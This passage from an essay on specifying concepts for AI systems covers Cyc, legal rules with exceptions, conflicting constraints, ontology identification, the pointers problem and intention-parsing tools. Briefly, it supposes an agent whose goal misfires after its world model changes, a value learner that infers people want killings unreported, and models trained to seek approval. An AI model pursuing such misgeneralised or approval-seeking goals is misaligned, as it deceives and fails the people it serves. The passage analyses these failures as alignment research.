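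The agent would then receive an insurer's accounts showing premiums of 100 million, claims of 70 million, expenses of 25 million and policyholder dividends of 8 million. The ratio is 95% under the first definition and 103% under the second, so prices should rise only under the second. The researchers would ask the agent whether prices should rise, without mentioning the ratio. A simple program would grade the answers. To check that the agent can do the arithmetic, they would also include accounts for which both definitions lead to the same decision. They would separately ask it to define the term.

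If the agent recited the new definition but made the old decision, the ontology would have changed only what the agent says. If the agent's decisions consistently changed with the definition, the definition would be guiding its behavior. A third group of agents should get the new definition as an ordinary sentence. If they did equally well, the effect would be due to the information rather than the ontology's formal structure.

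Following a formula in a prompt is still a modest achievement. For a stricter test, researchers would look inside the model, separately under each definition, for the pattern that distinguishes ratios above 100% from those below. They would then change that pattern without changing the accounts. If the decision changed too, and the pattern varied with the dividends only under the second definition, the ontology would have changed a concept that the model uses.

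Terms for visible things need to be tested with pictures. For example, one ontology could count a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, and the other could count them as a cyclist. An agent that applied both definitions correctly to written descriptions but not to photographs would have learned to reason with the new term without connecting it to what is visible in an image.

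## Whether operators can write down the concepts they care about

All of these methods start with a person writing down concepts, rules or both. In the driving example, the operator's rule was short and correct, and only the network's concepts were wrong. Real operators may leave out concepts that matter, write rules that fail in unusual cases, or disagree about what the words mean.

### Cyc

The largest attempt to write down common sense by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of what his team wrote: a person has to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave such facts out because their authors assume everyone knows them.

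In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. By 1995 the team had spent about a hundred person-years on the project and had written about a million statements by hand, using roughly 100,000 concepts. According to Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc*, the total eventually reached 30 million statements, which took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million. Each statement cost only about $7, but nobody knew how many would be enough. Lenat predicted that Cyc would eventually start learning by reading texts and running its own experiments, but Liu finds no evidence that it ever became generally intelligent.

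Cyc had some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc applied the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. This rule has exceptions, but they do little harm if the result is only a lead for an investigator.

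It is hard to tell how much of the disappointment was due to the method. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the reception outside Lenat's company as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. Wolfram calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), but he never managed to use it. Marcus argues in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that machines still need to represent common sense and reason about it, whether or not they use Cyc.

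Cyc is good evidence against trying to write down everything in advance, but weaker evidence against writing down only what an operator needs, such as the few quantities in a water-tank shield or the 41 labels in the road videos.

### Rules with exceptions

Even a single rule can be hard to write down completely. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with the case of a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, so a more precise definition of "vehicle" wouldn't help decide this case, and one has to know what the rule is for.

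An operator could write the rule with an exception for ambulances:

$$\forall x: \; \text{vehicle}(x) \wedge \neg\big(\text{ambulance}(x) \wedge \text{emergency}(x)\big) \rightarrow \text{forbidden}(x).$$

But this adds two concepts, and the network can learn either one wrongly. Fuzzy logic's softer "all" controls only how much a rule's failures count, so the operator still has to specify which cases are legitimate exceptions. The researchers who wrote the constraints for the road videos avoided the problem by leaving out the rule that pedestrians cross at crossings. Their remaining rules were safer to enforce, but the system got no help from a pattern that usually holds.

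Hart thought that such gaps were unavoidable, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and that officials have to use their judgement in unclear cases. A system that applies its rules automatically has no such official unless the operator provides a way to refer unclear cases to a person.

### Wrong rules and conflicting rules

Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can make a system perform worse. For example, suppose a deer crosses the road under the road-video rule that anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The extractor gives 0.9 for "crossing" and 0.06 for "pedestrian or cyclist". A probabilistic layer that enforces the rule drops the case in which something else is crossing, then rescales the rest:

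$$P(\text{crossing}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.06}{0.9 \times 0.06 + 0.1} \approx 0.35.$$

The extractor had detected the deer correctly, and the rule overrode it. A training penalty might do less damage, because the network can break the rule where the data clearly contradict it. A layer's guarantee is therefore useful only if the rules are true.

Reasonable rules can also conflict. One engineer might require the car to stop for pedestrians, while another requires it to keep moving on a railway crossing. If a pedestrian is on a railway crossing, the two rules together permit neither action. The probabilistic layer described earlier doesn't flag this. It gives the combination no weight and decides from the others. Suppose the extractor gives 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.99 for "railway crossing":

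| Situation | Probability | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and railway crossing | 0.891 | None |
| Pedestrian only | 0.009 | Stop |
| Railway crossing only | 0.099 | Go |
| Neither | 0.001 | Stop or go |

After rescaling, the probability that the car goes is about 0.91. The layer in effect follows the rule whose condition the extractor detects with more confidence, although neither engineer chose this behavior.

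Operators may also disagree about the vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* notes that practitioners may create different lists of symbols with different definitions. One team's "pedestrian" might include a person on an electric scooter and another's might not. If the teams combine their rules without noticing this, the software will treat the two concepts as one.

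### Ontology identification

Even an operator's complete and correct definition can fail if the system later represents the world in different terms. In alignment theory, an agent's ontology is its own model of what exists, which may differ from the one its programmers had in mind. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the programmers' concepts in the agent's model.

*Ontology identification*, an article on the website Arbital, uses the example of an agent meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal seems easy to define, because a carbon atom is part of a diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Programmers who knew about atoms but not about nuclei might give the agent a world model that represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 and lists the atoms it bonds with. They might then tell the agent to maximise the number of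 type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

Then the agent finds evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. If it switches to a model of particles and fields, that model may contain no type-6 objects, in which case the goal no longer refers to anything. If its design only allows models of worlds made of atoms, the simplest explanation of its observations is a gigantic computer, made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would try to create diamonds in the imagined world around this computer, and it isn't clear what it would do in the real world as a result.

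A person would decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and go on making diamonds. The article calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known candidate formula for it.

One suggestion is to describe a diamond's structure so that software can search for it in any new model. The software might look for objects that contain six each of three kinds of smaller part, with each object bound to four others like it. This fits carbon-12, which has six protons, six neutrons and six electrons. But about 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has a seventh neutron. If the software applied the description literally, an atom would count only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12. The probability of that is about $0.989^5 \approx 0.95$, so roughly 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond wouldn't count.

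The operator could decide that neutrons don't matter, but that decision wouldn't follow from the old definition. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Knowing every fact about a chimpanzee's brain doesn't settle how much people should care about the chimpanzee. Translating a concept can therefore require a new decision about values.

The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but it would also need to find "programmers" in its new model. The problem may also arise long before an agent discovers new physics, because a more efficient way of representing diamonds would be enough to cause it. An operator who has found the "pedestrian" pattern in a network may have to find it again after further training.

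### A formula for translating goals

De Blanc (2011) made an early attempt at the missing formula in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Each of his models has a finite list of states. A matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation the agent can make in each state.

A map $\phi$ turns each state $s$ of the new model into probabilities for the states $t$ of the old one. The old utility function $U_0$ then supplies the new one:

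$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_0(t).$$

To find $\phi$, the software also fits a second map, $\psi$, in the opposite direction. It adjusts both so that each model can stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, for example, it should be able to translate the state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back:

$$T_1^x \approx \psi\, T_0^x\, \phi, \qquad A_1 \approx A_0\, \phi.$$

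De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The search got stuck in several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

| New square | Corresponding old square |
|---|---|
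| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent's goal carries over as one would hope, with a utility of 1 for the new right end and 0 for every other square. A goal in the middle carries over less clearly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old second square, the formula would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5. The operator might have wanted that third, middle square to count fully or not at all.

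The method compares only how states behave and what the agent observes in them, not their names. If two rooms look and behave the same, it can't determine which one the operator meant. The same kind of ambiguity allows reasoning shortcuts. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that the difficulty starts with the operator's own concepts. People care about latent variables, the parts of their model of the world that they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees and other people's happiness. They also want these things to be a certain way in reality, so someone who wants a missing friend to be happy isn't satisfied by merely believing it.

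This makes it hard to learn what people value from their judgements. Suppose an AI system shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. People give a low rank to a world with mass graves in the news, but don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system may then learn that people prefer mass killings to go unreported. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but people can't predict all the consequences, and some actions may involve things that their models of the world don't include.

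Some concepts also refer to things that don't exist. A person may value the happiness of ghosts, for example, but the system can't make ghosts happy. If it uses the person's model of the world, it will repeat the person's mistakes, but a better model may not include the things the person values.

Wentworth doesn't think every concept has this problem. Trees, for example, are a real pattern that a very different mind could also find. His later work on natural abstractions is based on this idea.

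Large language models seem to make the intended concept easier to find, since they use words like "diamond" competently. But after finding the concept, an operator still has to make the system act on it. A model can interpret a request correctly and still have learned in training to produce whatever earns approval.

### What explicit knowledge contributes

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a written ontology can record where a goal came from, who may change it, how important it is and what evidence would show that it has been achieved. Software can then detect conflicts and unauthorised changes. According to the survey, however, an ontology can't determine which values a system should adopt.

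Definitions also give people something to argue about. The formula for forbidden vehicles makes it obvious, as the original sentence didn't, that someone has to define "emergency". In a search through a learned model, relations such as carbon's four bonds can rule out many wrong candidates, but the definition alone can't establish which remaining candidate is right, or what the operator would want in a case nobody considered.

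### Language models that draft the knowledge

One reply to the failure of Cyc is that people no longer need to write everything themselves. Researchers have tested this in narrow settings. Drafted rules helped the agent in the factory game, but the drafted spatial relations for Kangaroo needed adjusting through play.

Both tests measured success at a goal the researchers had already fixed, so they don't show whether a language model can write the rules for a goal that its operator finds hard to state. As with concept labels from pretrained models, a model's draft saves work, but somebody still has to check it.

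Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, propose combining language models with a system like Cyc, but they don't test the combination. Cyc can list every step of an argument and document where each piece of knowledge came from, so a person can audit the result.

### Systems that parse intentions

Other researchers want software to check operators' requests before they are carried out. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) addresses factories in which several automated systems share energy and equipment. Engineers usually turn goals into machine settings and then discard the reasons, so nobody can tell when two goals conflict or when a goal is out of date.

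In their design, a language model translates each request into an intention with four parts: a goal, a general strategy, requirements and the context in which the request applies. The model may use only terms from the factory's ontology. Ordinary software then compares the new intention with all the active ones.

Markaj and colleagues tested this in one simulated scenario. A production scheduler asks for a batch from 14:00 to 16:00 that draws about 92% of peak load, and an energy manager asks to keep the load below 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. The software found the overlap, reported that the batch would exceed the limit by 12 percentage points, and suggested delaying the batch until 17:00 or reducing its demand. The software only gives advice, so a person or the system responsible for the batch has to accept the change.

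This shows that the parts can work together, but the scenario was easy. Both requests contained exact times and percentages for the same quantity, so the language model had little to interpret. A request to "keep energy use reasonable" would be a better test. The system also has no step for operators to confirm that the parsed version matches what they meant, though the researchers plan to add one. Without it, the software could misread two requests and still classify them as consistent.

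### Repairing concepts in dialogue

In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) doubt that anyone can fully define words like "clear" or "professional" in advance, because their meaning depends on the task. In their example, someone asks an AI system to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The person has bold shapes and little text in mind, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. If the person replies that the result is "too childish", that still doesn't specify whether to change the colours, the pictures or the amount of text.

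They propose that the system show its interpretation as an editable structure. This would list the features it treats as relevant, the value it has chosen for each, how they depend on one another, any limits, and what matters most. The person could add "amount of text" to the list, put readability above novelty, or change the interpretation indirectly, for instance by mentioning that children will see the poster from across a hallway. The two sides don't need identical concepts, because the dialogue can stop once the remaining differences no longer matter for the task.

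This would suit Hart's unclear cases, since people could settle them as they arise. So far it is only a proposal. Subramonyam and colleagues apply it to problems users reported with three earlier systems, one of which wrote quiz questions about unimportant parts of a text. They suggest how a dialogue might have helped, but they ran no user study and acknowledge that their diagnoses may be wrong. They also don't claim that the displayed structure shows what happens inside the model, so a person could correct that structure without correcting the network's own concept.

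A user study could test whether such a dialogue helps operators state what they mean. Some operators would write rules for a task with the dialogue, and others would write rules for the same task without it. They would all then judge cases they hadn't considered while writing. The dialogue would have helped if the rules written with it matched the operators' own judgements more closely than the rules written without it.
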